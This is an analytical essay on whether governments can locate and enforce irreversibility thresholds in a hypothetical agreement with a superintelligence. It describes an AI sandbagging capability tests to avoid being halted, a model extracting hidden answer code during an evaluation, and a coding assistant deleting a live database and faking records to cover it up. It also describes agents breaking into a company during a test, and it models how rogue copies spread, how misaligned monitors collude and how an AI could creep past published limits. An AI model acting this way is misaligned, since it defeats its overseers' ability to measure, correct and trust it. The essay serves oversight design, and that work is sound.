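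R falls as the population grows, because suitable machines become harder to find. Suppose the AI could use 10,000 machines without permission, and R is 1.25 while nearly all of them are free. Once copies occupy a fifth of the machines, only four in five attempts to copy reach a free machine, so R falls to 1 and growth stops at about 2,000 copies. The shortage of machines limits the population, but humans would still have to push R below 1 to eliminate it.

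The discussion of *AI 2027 Rogue Replication Timeline*, a scenario about escaped AIs, suggests that a model of roughly human level would be too large for a rogue population to exceed a few million. Even a few million would be far too many for investigators to pursue one at a time. A superintelligence might need more hardware than such a model, or it might find a way to run on less.

A large copy can still be hard to find. An electricity bill might reveal a copy running in a garage, but one that rents machines in a commercial data centre looks much like any other customer. Buying computing and passing identity checks are also among the steps that present models do best. Cloud companies could make these steps harder by checking who their large customers are and what they are running, which would probably lower R more than searching private homes would. A stored copy can sit on a hard drive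 and use no power, so counting chips and monitoring electricity use can never establish that the last copy is gone.

Even if the copies could not be eliminated, the country might still be able to enforce its other terms. Suppose each of the 2,000 copies runs on 8 chips, for a total of 16,000. The agreement lets the AI use 100,000 of its million chips for its own purposes, so an AI that valued only its total computing would lose more than it gained by provoking the country to switch off the registered data centres. It would therefore keep to the chip cap even after the ban on outside copies could no longer be restored. It would lose this incentive once the outside copies had more than 100,000 chips, at about 12,500 copies.

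## Whether the threshold can be located in advance

A government that cannot count outside copies gains little from knowing that 12,500 would be too many. That limit and the others in the grid example, such as seven spoiled drills or 900 operators, come from assumed figures. A real government would have to work out its own limits before it crossed them.

### The case that humans can find it

There is a short argument that they can:

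1. Whether humans can reverse a breach depends on their own capacities as well as the AI's.
2. Humans can measure their own capacities, using drills, inventories and records of how long it takes to rebuild what is missing.
3. So humans can state a usable threshold without reading the AI's mind.

The first premise holds only while the AI's power has limits. If the AI could defeat anything humans tried, human capacities would make no difference, and the only threshold would be the moment the AI became that strong. In the grid example, the reserve is able, on the day of signing, to restore the terms, so its condition matters.

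The second premise is sound for people and equipment. A government can count operators, time a restart and measure fuel tanks without help from the AI. Willingness is harder to measure. Ministers can rehearse the decision to cut the power, but they know that no hospital will go dark. Officials may also want the results to look good, for instance if a manager would lose her job over a failed drill. Outside inspectors can guard against this bias, but nobody can make a rehearsal feel like the real decision.

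A state counts as recoverable only if humans have a strategy that works whatever the AI does. To locate the threshold, they therefore need to know how much the AI could obstruct the reserve, but not whether it wants to. Suppose a restart takes 3 days at signing and half a day longer each year as the reserve ages, while the hospitals have fuel for 6 days. The date of the point of no return then depends on how long the AI could delay the restart.

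| Delay the AI could cause | Point of no return |
|---|---|
| None | 6 years after signing |
| 1 day | 4 years after signing |
| 2 days | 2 years after signing |
| 3 days | The day of signing |

A drill that nobody opposes therefore gives only the latest possible date for the threshold, which here is year six. Each day of obstruction that the government fails to foresee makes that date two years earlier.

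Engineers can narrow this gap without understanding the AI by limiting what it can access. If the reserve's switches have no connection to any system the AI runs, the delay the AI could cause depends mostly on wiring that people can inspect. The AI might still persuade an operator to leave her post, a risk that inspecting the wiring would not reveal.

### An AI that hides what it can do

Tests of the AI itself might supply the missing half of the calculation, but the AI may have a reason to fail them. Mohseni models humans who test an AI and then decide whether to halt it or let it continue. The AI is either highly capable or not, and either aligned or misaligned. If it is highly capable, it can show this or pay a cost to hide it, and the test catches hiding with probability η (eta). His result rests on several assumptions:

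- Capability and alignment are independent, so capable AIs are no more likely than others to be misaligned.
- Humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, because on average they expect more harm than good from it.
- The AI gains V if humans let it continue and nothing if they halt it.
- Hiding costs less than (1 − η) × V, the value of continuing multiplied by the chance of getting away with it.
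- Highly capable AIs are rare enough that humans will let an AI continue if it looks weak.

Under these assumptions, Mohseni proves that every highly capable AI hides its capability in any stable outcome where neither side chooses at random. If humans halted AIs that looked weak, hiding would be pointless, so only weak AIs would look weak and humans would do better to let them continue. If humans let AIs that looked strong continue, no AI would need to hide, and humans would be accepting a risk they had already judged too high. So humans must halt AIs that look strong and let those that look weak continue, which means a capable AI gains by appearing weak. This holds for an aligned AI too, since it can't do any good once halted. Catching an AI hiding its capability therefore doesn't show that it is misaligned.

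The assumption that highly capable AIs are rare can be strict. Suppose a highly capable AI is worth 10 to humans if it is aligned and −100 if it isn't, and one in five is misaligned. The average is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so humans halt. If a weak AI is worth 1 and tests catch half of all attempts to hide capability, humans will trust weak-looking AIs only if the proportion of all AIs that are highly capable is at most 1 / (1 + 0.5 × 12), or one in seven. Above that proportion, the model has no stable outcome unless somebody chooses at random.

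Mohseni concludes that evaluation fails to reveal capability when an AI hides it. That is true only if tests never catch hiding. If they catch it half the time, and one AI in ten is highly capable, a weak test result lowers the chance that the AI is highly capable from 10% to about 5%. This is some information, but not much to base an agreement on. Mohseni also cites experiments in which researchers got language models to deliberately underperform on capability tests. These experiments show that models can hide abilities, but not that a model would do so to avoid being halted.

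Humans who sign an agreement with a superintelligence already know that it is highly capable. It would want to hide whatever specifically triggers their response. Mohseni's alternative of tracking how much the AI still depends on humans creates the same incentive. An AI that expected a halt once it could run the chip plants alone might keep hiring people it no longer needed.

The condition on how much the AI gives up by hiding helps people choose between measurements. If continuing is worth 100 to the AI, it will give up as much as 50 to fake a result when tests catch half of all fakes, but no more than 1 when they catch 99%. The AI can easily fail an examination of its skills on purpose, but a drill in which people restart a region that it cannot reach would be much harder to fake.

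### AIs that watch other AIs

The agreement may cover many versions of an AI, and humans might use some of them to monitor the rest, a case Mohseni also models. Aligned versions leave humans a share x_a of the resources, and misaligned versions leave them nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned version with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources, so it keeps 1 − σq on average. An aligned version keeps 1 − x_a. If each version grows in proportion to what it keeps, the misaligned ones spread whenever σq is smaller than x_a.

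When the monitors come from the same population, detection gets worse as misalignment spreads. If z is the misaligned fraction and q₀ the chance of detection when every monitor is aligned, Mohseni sets q = q₀(1 − z). The two kinds grow equally fast when σq₀(1 − z) = x_a, which gives a tipping point at

z† = 1 − x_a / (σq₀)

The tipping point is 0.75 when x_a is 0.1, σ is 0.5 and q₀ is 0.8. Misaligned versions die out if they make up less than three-quarters of the population and take over if they make up more. Only q₀ varies in the table.

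| Detection with only aligned monitors (q₀) | Tipping point (z†) |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 75% |
| 0.6 | 67% |
| 0.4 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 33% |
| 0.25 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0% |

Overestimating q₀ by 0.2 hardly matters when detection is good, since the tipping point is then 67% rather than the 75% humans expect. But if they believe q₀ is 0.4 when it is really 0.2, they expect a tipping point of 50% when it is actually zero. If they believe q₀ is 0.8 when it is 0.4, they will think a population that is 60% misaligned is safe, although the misaligned versions are already taking over.

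The misaligned fraction is also hard to observe. In any round, the monitors catch a fraction z × q₀(1 − z) of the whole population. With q₀ at 0.8, that is 12.8% whether a fifth or four-fifths of the versions are misaligned. A government that saw only the number of detections could not tell whether misalignment was dying out or spreading.

Humans could still tell which side of the tipping point they are on without knowing z or q₀, because the detection rate q at the tipping point always equals x_a / σ, which is 0.2 here. They could plant versions that they know to be misaligned and count how many the monitors catch. If the monitors catch 30 out of 40, detection is well above 0.2 and the share of misaligned versions is falling. But misaligned monitors that recognised the planted versions could report those in order to look honest, while continuing to protect the others. Mohseni recommends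 drawing monitors from outside the population. Detection then no longer falls as misalignment spreads, so the tipping point disappears.

The timing of the threshold also depends on hidden quantities, such as how quickly less aligned versions of the AI outgrow the others. Mohseni simulates a transition in which the AI's independence rises from 0.1 to 1. Humans fall below their pre-AI standard of living 68% of the way through if the less aligned versions outgrow the others slowly, and 29% if they do so quickly. Nobody has measured which speed is realistic.

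### When the tests run out

Even an AI that cooperates with testing may be too capable for the tests to measure. A common measure of AI ability is the *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The main tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses more than a hundred software tasks. Since May 2026, it has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

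Other difficulties appear as models approach that ceiling, and scores can be too high as well as too low. In March METR (2026) reported that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis, and that correcting one mistake had cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In June METR (2026) found that its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how cheating was treated. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

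METR has since raised the 16-hour limit. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described AI capabilities as also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and open-ended ones that call for judgement. In one of these, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The 16-hour limit therefore applied only to one set of tasks, and people can write longer ones. But open-ended tasks need human judges, who may not be able to assess the work of an AI that understands the subject far better than they do.

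A single measure of capability would also provide little information about a power grid. METR (2026) noted in January that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision than for software, and that one model's horizon for making coffee was about two minutes. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data published by OpenAI and Google, that time horizons from benchmarks greatly overstate what AI does on real research tasks. If he is right, AI would reach a threshold based on these scores too early, but it would reach it too late if it deliberately scored below its ability.

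Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold written in advance, a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks during ten business days of access to assess whether the model would cause such an acceleration at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so. A longer METR study followed in November. It found, according to thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's Ajeya Cotra said it looked to her as if the threshold had already been crossed.

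That is one researcher's reading, and some of the key findings are redacted. Still, the episode shows that people can name a threshold in advance and notice only afterwards that it was crossed. If an agreement had set the threshold at a doubling of speed, a range of 1.3 to 3 would not have settled whether Anthropic had crossed it.

Drills have less of this trouble because the standard they test against doesn't change. However capable the AI becomes, the hospitals still have six days of fuel, and a drill can show whether a restart fits into that time. The ceiling returns only when the organisers want to know how the reserve would cope with opposition. They could hire hackers or use present AI models to play the AI, and the delay these caused would be a minimum for the delay a superintelligence could cause.

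### Gradual change and its warning signs

Climate scientists and ecologists have long tried to predict when a gradually changing system will tip into a different state. In *Early-Warning Signals for Critical Transitions* (2009), the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues described a sign that many such systems show as they approach certain kinds of tipping point. They recover more slowly from small disturbances, so their fluctuations grow and last longer.

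A simple model shows why fluctuations start growing some time before a system reaches its threshold. In the model, each day's deviation from normal is a fraction a of the previous day's, plus a random shock. The variance of the deviations, which measures how widely they spread, is then 1 / (1 − a²) times the variance of the shocks. It is 1.3 times as large when a is 0.5, 5.3 times when a is 0.9 and 50 times when a is 0.99. The threshold is at a = 1, where the system no longer recovers.

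Warning signs have worked in at least one experiment. Michael Pace and colleagues reported in 2017 that they had slowly fertilised a lake and stopped once the signs passed limits set in advance. Algal growth soon subsided, while a lake they kept fertilising had a large bloom.

Attempts to predict a date have been much less successful. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used sea temperatures to estimate that the Atlantic's main system of currents would collapse around the middle of this century, most probably between 2025 and 2095. Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues tried the method on other data in *Uncertainties Too Large to Predict Tipping Times* (2024) and got dates from 2050 to 8065. They objected that the method assumes past trends will continue in a particular way, that one series of measurements may not represent the whole system, and that old records have gaps. The currents could still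 collapse, but the data aren't good enough to predict when.

This record supports a rule for stopping when a warning sign appears more than it supports a forecast of the date. In the grid example, the equivalent sign would be operators taking longer and longer to fix small faults. But an AI that runs the grid well fixes most faults before anyone notices them, so it removes the fluctuations that would have given the warning. The country could restore them by having people run one region permanently. That region would serve as a control, like an untouched lake in an experiment, showing how well people cope when they stay in practice. The government could then compare the rest of the reserve with it.

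Scheffer and colleagues warned that a large enough shock can tip a system before any warning sign appears. In lakes, such shocks are accidental, but an AI could choose when to cause one.

In one respect the government has an easier task than the climate scientists, who have to infer the threshold from how the system fluctuates. The government knows the six-day limit from the start and has to track how quickly the reserve is approaching it.

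### Terms for a world nobody has seen

A threshold may also be wrong because the people who wrote it could not imagine the world in which it would apply. If they know what might happen but not which possibility will occur, they can write a term for each case. This is harder when their list of cases is incomplete, and harder still when the world that arrives is so unfamiliar that they would not have understood a description of it. A careful tenant taking a long lease on a neon sign could have foreseen that wartime lighting restrictions might make the lease worthless. A cap on chips might become meaningless because the AI had found a way to compute without them, and nobody can list all the ways this could happen.

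Contract law has partial remedies. The parties can leave some decisions until they know more, but agree in advance on the standard for making them. For example, the agreement could require that people be able to restore power to every hospital before its emergency supply runs out, instead of requiring 900 operators. That standard would still make sense whether the future grid needed 50 operators or 5,000. The parties could also name an arbitrator to settle disputes, or agree to renegotiate when circumstances change.

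Leaving decisions until later is also risky when one party is getting stronger. A superintelligence would argue before the arbitrator, perhaps about technology that only it understood. A fixed number is harder to argue away, although it may no longer measure anything useful. The country could keep both the number and the arbitrator, with the number in force until humans who don't rely on the AI's advice have agreed to replace it.

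Thresholds that describe the AI are more vulnerable to unforeseen change than thresholds that describe human needs. Nobody can predict what a superintelligence will run on in thirty years, but people who lose their clean water will still need it back within a few days.

### Levels of warning

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, propose a scale of warnings for the loss of control over AI. They wrote it for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, and took the method from Cold War intelligence services, which kept lists of things an enemy would do before an attack. Their list has seven kinds of behaviour, including deception, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources without permission. The warning level depends on how often and where these behaviours appear.

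| Level | What observers have found, in outline |
|---|---|
| 0 | None of the behaviours |
| 1 | Cases only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated cases in real use, or several studies that find the same behaviour |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across real uses, or two or more behaviours together |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, strategic concealment, three or more behaviours in one case, measurable harm |
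| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, correction ineffective, harm at scale |

By Level 5, corrections no longer work, so reaching it is too late to serve as a warning. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma says Levels 3 and 4 differ in whether humans could in theory still reverse the situation. At Level 3 they can, but at Level 4 this ability may start to break down. Level 3 is therefore the last dependable warning. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues accept that by Level 4 the systems may already be in large-scale use and may act too fast for humans to respond. A Level 5 emergency in one country could still warn others if their own AIs had not yet reached that level.

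The levels can also make a reversible event look irreversible. In 2025 a coding assistant deleted a company's live database, invented more than 4,000 user records to cover this up and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the incident as quickly contained, yet it showed several signs of Level 4. It involved concealment and measurable harm, and they connect this kind of conduct with three of their seven behaviours. Because "and/or" joins some of the criteria, it isn't clear how many an event has to meet.

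A larger gap is that the scale measures what AIs do but not what humans can still do. Applied only to the AI in the grid example, it would stay at Level 0 through all seven spoiled drills because nobody saw anything wrong. It would rise to Level 4 or 5 only when the reserve tried to take over the grid and failed, more than six years after the point of no return. If the operators simply retired, the level would never change, because the AI would have done nothing the scale counts. The American military's DEFCON scale, one of the models that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite, describes the defenders' readiness. A second scale of that kind, based on restart times and fuel stocks, would have shown the effect of the retirements and, if the drills excluded the AI, of the spoiling too.

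The scale gives officials agreed points at which to act. The RAND study of AI emergencies found that these were missing. The scale is most useful at the lower levels, where catching an AI deceiving its testers gives humans a reason to check their defences while those defences still work.

### Which of the thresholds is easiest to find

Humans can measure something about each way of losing their means of enforcement, but not equally much.

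| What is lost | What humans can measure | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The ability to do without the AI | Operators, restart times, stocks of fuel | How much the AI could obstruct a restart |
| Infrastructure worth taking back | The cost of taking back each service | The cost of several failures at once, and what people would put up with |
| The ability to remove copies | How fast searchers find copies planted for practice | How many copies exist, where they are and how fast they multiply |

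The easiest threshold to locate is the point at which people can no longer do without the AI. Human needs set this limit and change slowly, and the government can make the most important measurements itself by examining people and machines. If the AI is kept out of the test, it has little chance to conceal anything. Physical separation reduces the remaining uncertainty, which is about how much the AI could interfere.

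The threshold for entrenchment is harder to locate in advance. Engineers can estimate the cost of restoring one port, but the damage from losing the ports and the grid together depends on connections that may come to light only when both fail. The threshold also depends on how much damage a government would accept, which is a political question. Pollsters can ask voters how many days of blackout they would accept in response to a breach, but voters may answer differently on the third day. A government can still learn that the damage from withdrawing is growing, but this doesn't show at what point ministers would give up on withdrawal.

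The threshold for self-sustaining replication is the most sharply defined in theory, a reproduction number of 1, but the hardest to locate in practice. The AI controls most of what determines that number and benefits from keeping it hidden. A practice search shows how quickly people find copies hidden by other people, but a superintelligence would choose better hiding places. Tests of whether present models can copy themselves have the same limits as other capability tests.

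## Using an uncertain threshold to set a standard

Even the easiest threshold to measure, the point at which people can no longer do without the AI, will be estimated as a range of dates, but the government still has to decide how often to inspect and how fast the reserve must act. The 36-day response in the grid example looked fast enough because the example assumed it was known that the breach would become irreversible after 60 days.

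### How uncertainty shortens the deadline

Suppose the engineers' best estimate of 60 days is a median, so the true time is equally likely to be longer or shorter. Such estimates are often wrong by a multiplicative factor. For example, the breach might run twice or half as fast as expected. A *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, describes these errors. If one standard deviation is a factor of 2, there is about a two-in-three chance that the true time is between 30 and 120 days. If it is a factor of 4, that range widens to between 15 and 240 days.

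Suppose also that the country accepts a 5% chance of responding too late, a figure that serves only as an illustration. Its response then has to fit within the 5th percentile, the time that the breach has a 5% chance of beating. For a median m and a standard deviation of a factor s, this is

m / s^1.645

because the 5th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.645 standard deviations below the middle.

| One standard deviation | 5th percentile | Chance that a 36-day response is too late |
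|---|---|---|
| A factor of 1.36 | 36 days | 5% |
| A factor of 1.5 | 31 days | 10% |
| A factor of 2 | 19 days | 23% |
| A factor of 4 | 6 days | 36% |

The median is 60 days in every row. A response that has 24 days to spare at the median fails the standard by 17 days if the estimate is uncertain by a factor of 2, and by 30 days if it is uncertain by a factor of 4.

Halving the uncertainty factor would help more than doubling the best estimate. If the engineers' best estimate for the breach rose to 120 days but they were still unsure by a factor of 4, the 5th percentile would rise only from 6 days to 12. If their best estimate stayed at 60 days but the uncertainty fell to a factor of 2, the 5th percentile would rise to 19 days. Planning around the average would be worse, because a few very long times pull it up, and a government that used it would relax its standard as its uncertainty grew.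 With a best estimate of 60 days, the average is 76 days at a factor of 2 and 157 days at a factor of 4.

The 5th percentile also determines how good verification has to be. The reserve needs 14 days once the government has decided to act. At a factor of 2, that leaves about 5 days to detect the breach, attribute it and decide. These steps took 22 days in the original response. At a factor of 4, the reserve would be too late even if inspectors noticed the breach the moment it began. No improvement in verification could then meet the standard, so the country would have to speed up the reserve, slow down the breach or learn more about the threshold.

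Even the 5% is optimistic, because the AI chooses how to break the terms. Suppose it has five ways to do so, each with an independent 5% chance of outrunning the response, and it knows which of them would succeed. The chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the country would have to limit the risk from each to about 1%, which at a factor of 2 shortens the deadline from 19 days to 12.

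### Lines set short of the danger

When nobody knows exactly where an irreversibility threshold lies, people can act on a *proxy line*, a measurable limit set short of the threshold. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) discusses an example. A well-known paper put the critical threshold for the large polar ice sheets somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million of atmospheric carbon dioxide, and proposed 350, the safe end of the range, as the boundary.

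In the grid example, a proxy line could be a restart time of four days in a test region. People can measure this with a clock, and the AI would find it hard to fake if engineers had cut the region off from every system the AI runs. The reserve would also cross this line before reaching the danger point, because the hospitals have fuel for six days, which leaves two days for whatever the AI might do to obstruct a real restart. The number of operators on the payroll would be a poor substitute because it would include people who have forgotten the job. Deaths during a blackout are observable and hard to fake, but they come too late to serve as a warning.

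AI developers are now discussing a proxy threshold for superintelligence. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI would base these thresholds mainly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) traces the idea to an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published eight days earlier.

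Perplexity is easy for a developer to measure, but it meets the other requirements poorly. Pachocki concedes that laboratories cannot easily compare their figures and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which draws on reporting by TechCrunch. A model could therefore become much more dangerous through better reasoning without crossing the threshold. OpenAI's published figures also come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

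The cost of setting a line too early depends mostly on what happens when the line is crossed. If the restart time lengthens by half a day a year, as before, the reserve reaches the four-day line in year two. If the AI could do nothing to obstruct a restart, that is four years before the real threshold. If crossing the line triggers extra training at an assumed $50 million a year, the country has spent $200 million sooner than it needed to. If crossing it stops the AI from expanding, at an assumed cost of $5 billion a year, those four years cost $20 billion. The extra training therefore belongs at the early line, and the halt to expansion belongs nearer the threshold.

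A limit set early can also lose credibility. Atmospheric carbon dioxide has already passed 350 parts per million, and the polar ice sheets are still there. They may turn out to have passed a tipping point already, but people who see a limit crossed without visible harm have less reason to take the next one seriously.

### What groups do when they don't know where the danger starts

In a 2012 experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg tested whether people will pay to stay clear of a threshold when they don't know where it is. 400 students played in groups of ten. Each had €11 to spend on up to 20 poker chips for the group. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the other ten €1 each, and every chip bought earned each group member €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, but the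 pledges weren't binding.

When the players knew the threshold was 150, eight of ten groups reached it. In each of the two groups that failed, one player had broken a pledge. When the players knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups reached it.

The results were very different when a spinning wheel set the threshold between 100 and 200 after everyone had bought their chips. Nine groups out of ten bought too few to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and the tenth had a 7% chance. These groups had proposed higher targets than the groups that knew the threshold, an average of 166 chips compared with 152, but they bought an average of only 77. When both the threshold and the loss were uncertain, three groups out of ten had some chance of avoiding the loss, and the highest chance was 20%. All four groups that had a chance fell short of the threshold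 set by the wheel.

The players were responding to their incentives. Suppose the threshold could be anywhere in a range w chips wide, and the group is aiming for the top of the range to be safe. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 but gives up the €0.05 it would have earned her, so she gains €0.95. She also adds 1/w to the chance of losing €15. Holding back therefore pays if 15/w is less than 0.95, that is, if w is more than about 15.8.

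In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg tested that prediction with ranges of different widths around 150. Each row of the table covers ten groups.

| Possible thresholds | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 | 46% |
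| 100–200 | 0 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 row still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. In the next row, where the range is only ten chips wider, every group failed. A small reduction in uncertainty can therefore make a large difference near the dividing line and almost none far from it.

Better knowledge would probably arrive after people had already begun to hold back. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had groups of six contribute money over ten rounds towards an unknown threshold between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some groups unexpectedly learned that the threshold was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. At a threshold of $120, the middle of every range, three of the ten groups with no warning would have succeeded, compared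 with four of the ten given the vaguer warning and seven of the ten given the precise one. With so few groups, these differences could be due to chance, but the precise warning did raise contributions in the later rounds by more than chance would explain. Only two of the ten groups with the precise warning gave the $132 that would have guaranteed success, though this was just $22 per player.

### How far this applies to a much stronger party

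In these games, everybody loses if the group misses the threshold. Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* describes this as nature herself enforcing the agreement. But an AI that wants to escape its terms gains by crossing the threshold, so knowing exactly where the threshold lies would help the AI rather than deter it. The experiments therefore provide no evidence about whether such an AI would comply.

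An uncertain threshold can weaken cooperation among the humans. The reserve of human operators needs money and people from every region of the country, and each region would like the others to provide them. Each company may save money by handing one more service to the AI, but together the companies could make the AI impossible to remove. If nobody knows how many operators or independent services are enough, each region or company can hope that its own share makes little difference.

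The same arithmetic gives some grounds for optimism. Regions can tolerate more uncertainty about the threshold when the potential loss is larger or contributing costs less. If we assume that a failed reserve would cost each region $10 billion and that training an operator costs $1 million, a region acting only in its own interest would keep paying as long as the uncertainty spanned fewer than 10,000 operators. Regions could therefore keep funding cheap precautions even if they knew the threshold only very roughly. Restraint that costs billions, such as refusing to let the AI run the ports, is much more vulnerable to free-riding.

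As *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) points out, earlier experiments also told players the odds of each possible threshold. Nobody could give a government those odds for a superintelligence. Some studies found that groups did worse without known odds, while others found no significant effect, according to the review in *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*.

A proxy line may restore some certainty, since everybody knows where it is. But crossing it does no damage by itself, so humans have to penalize it. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest copying the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and restricts trade with countries that have not joined. A national government could similarly cut the funds of any region that failed to train its share of the operators.

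### What an AI could do with a published line

Suppose the government announces that it will cut the power if inspectors find more than 25,000 chips above the cap. The AI can then run 25,000 extra chips without risking a power cut. This does no harm if the country could tolerate that many extra chips indefinitely, so the government should set the threshold on the assumption that the AI will always run as many chips as it allows.

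Several lines may each pass this test and still fail together. Suppose the agreement allows a restart time of up to 4.5 days and a fuel stock as low as 5 days, and the AI could delay a restart by one day. If only the restart time reaches its limit, the original six days of fuel would still leave half a day to spare. If only the fuel stock reaches its limit, the original three-day restart would leave a full day. But if both reach their limits, the delayed restart would take 5.5 days and the fuel would last only 5. A single line on the gap between fuel stock and restart time would prevent this.

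The government could also keep the figure secret. Suppose it picks a random number between 0 and 50,000 before each inspection and leaves it with an auditor, and the AI loses 100,000 chips if it exceeds the cap by more than that number. Each extra chip then adds a 1 in 50,000 chance of losing 100,000, an expected loss of two chips for a gain of one, so the AI does best to stay at the cap. The penalty has to be large compared with the range. If it were only 10,000 chips, the AI would gain by running thousands of extra ones.

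A superintelligence might discover the secret or persuade the auditor to reveal it. Secrecy may also weaken the human side, because people cooperate less when they cannot tell how much is enough. The government can reduce this problem by publishing what each region owes and hiding only the figure that triggers a punishment.

The other danger is that an AI approaches the threshold in steps too small to count as violations. If inspectors compare each reading with the previous one and ignore changes of up to 1%, an AI that adds 1% a month will have about 12.7% more chips after a year without failing an inspection. Comparing every reading with the original cap prevents this. Ordinary counting errors can still hide a small, steady excess, but inspectors can find it by averaging their results. If each count is typically off by 10,000 chips, they cannot recognise an excess of 5,000 on one visit.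 Over 16 visits, the typical error in the average falls to 2,500, half the excess.

With monthly visits, that takes 16 months. The AI needed 18 months to ruin the reserve by spoiling drills, so statistics of this kind might give barely enough warning. They also work only if the errors are independent. If the AI made every count too low by the same amount, averaging the counts would not reveal it.

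Small steps also put pressure on the humans. When taking back the grid would be worse for the government than accepting any one step, it has a reason to move the line slightly each time. After ten such decisions, it may be defending a line it would never have agreed to at the start.

### Thresholds that AI developers set for themselves

AI companies have some experience of setting a capability threshold in advance and then reaching it. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (2023), which the company called a "living document", set out how it would track and guard against dangerous capabilities. Under the 2025 revision, models with "High" capability needed safeguards before release, and models with "Critical" capability needed them during development. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that an internal group advises on whether the safeguards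 are enough and that management decides.

A model counts as Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned run was still on hold (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

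By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra was Critical. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model would be available soon, but that at first only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) added that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

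The line worked well in one respect. OpenAI tightened its controls at the start of the 25 days it needed to get from suspicion to a firm conclusion, a period longer than the 19-day deadline in the grid example. It also accepted that monitoring would take substantial computing power, by its own estimate about a fifth as much as the work being monitored.

The line was less successful as a warning. In July, before OpenAI had rated any model Critical, its agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test. Serious harm was possible before a model reached the line, so the line came too late to warn of it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had called the Critical cyber threshold extremely high.

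Reaching the line did not prevent a release either, since the framework requires only sufficient safeguards and OpenAI itself judged whether they were sufficient. ailabwatch objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the commitment was weak because the document did not state how much assurance the safeguards had to provide. The lines can also change. The 2025 revision dropped persuasion as a category, along with its Critical threshold, a decision that thezvi found unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. An agreement with a superintelligence would need a line for persuasion more than most agreements would. When Astra approached the top cyber level, OpenAI began rewriting the framework again, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The August changes made the rules stricter, but OpenAI could also relax them.

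In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Still, according to InfoCom, Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks later that year, a decision it described as unrelated to any security incident.

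Two companies are a small sample, and OpenAI's conduct in August is known mainly from its own account. Still, both cases suggest that a company keeps to its own limits while the disadvantage is tolerable, and that the disadvantage grows when rivals continue their work. OpenAI complained in November that it had paused work in September without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. The developers' problem resembles the one in Barrett and Dannenberg's games, where each player who pays for safety also helps those who don't pay. A government that enforces an agreement with an AI while neighbouring countries ignore violations would face similar pressure.

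### A fixed rule or a decision each time

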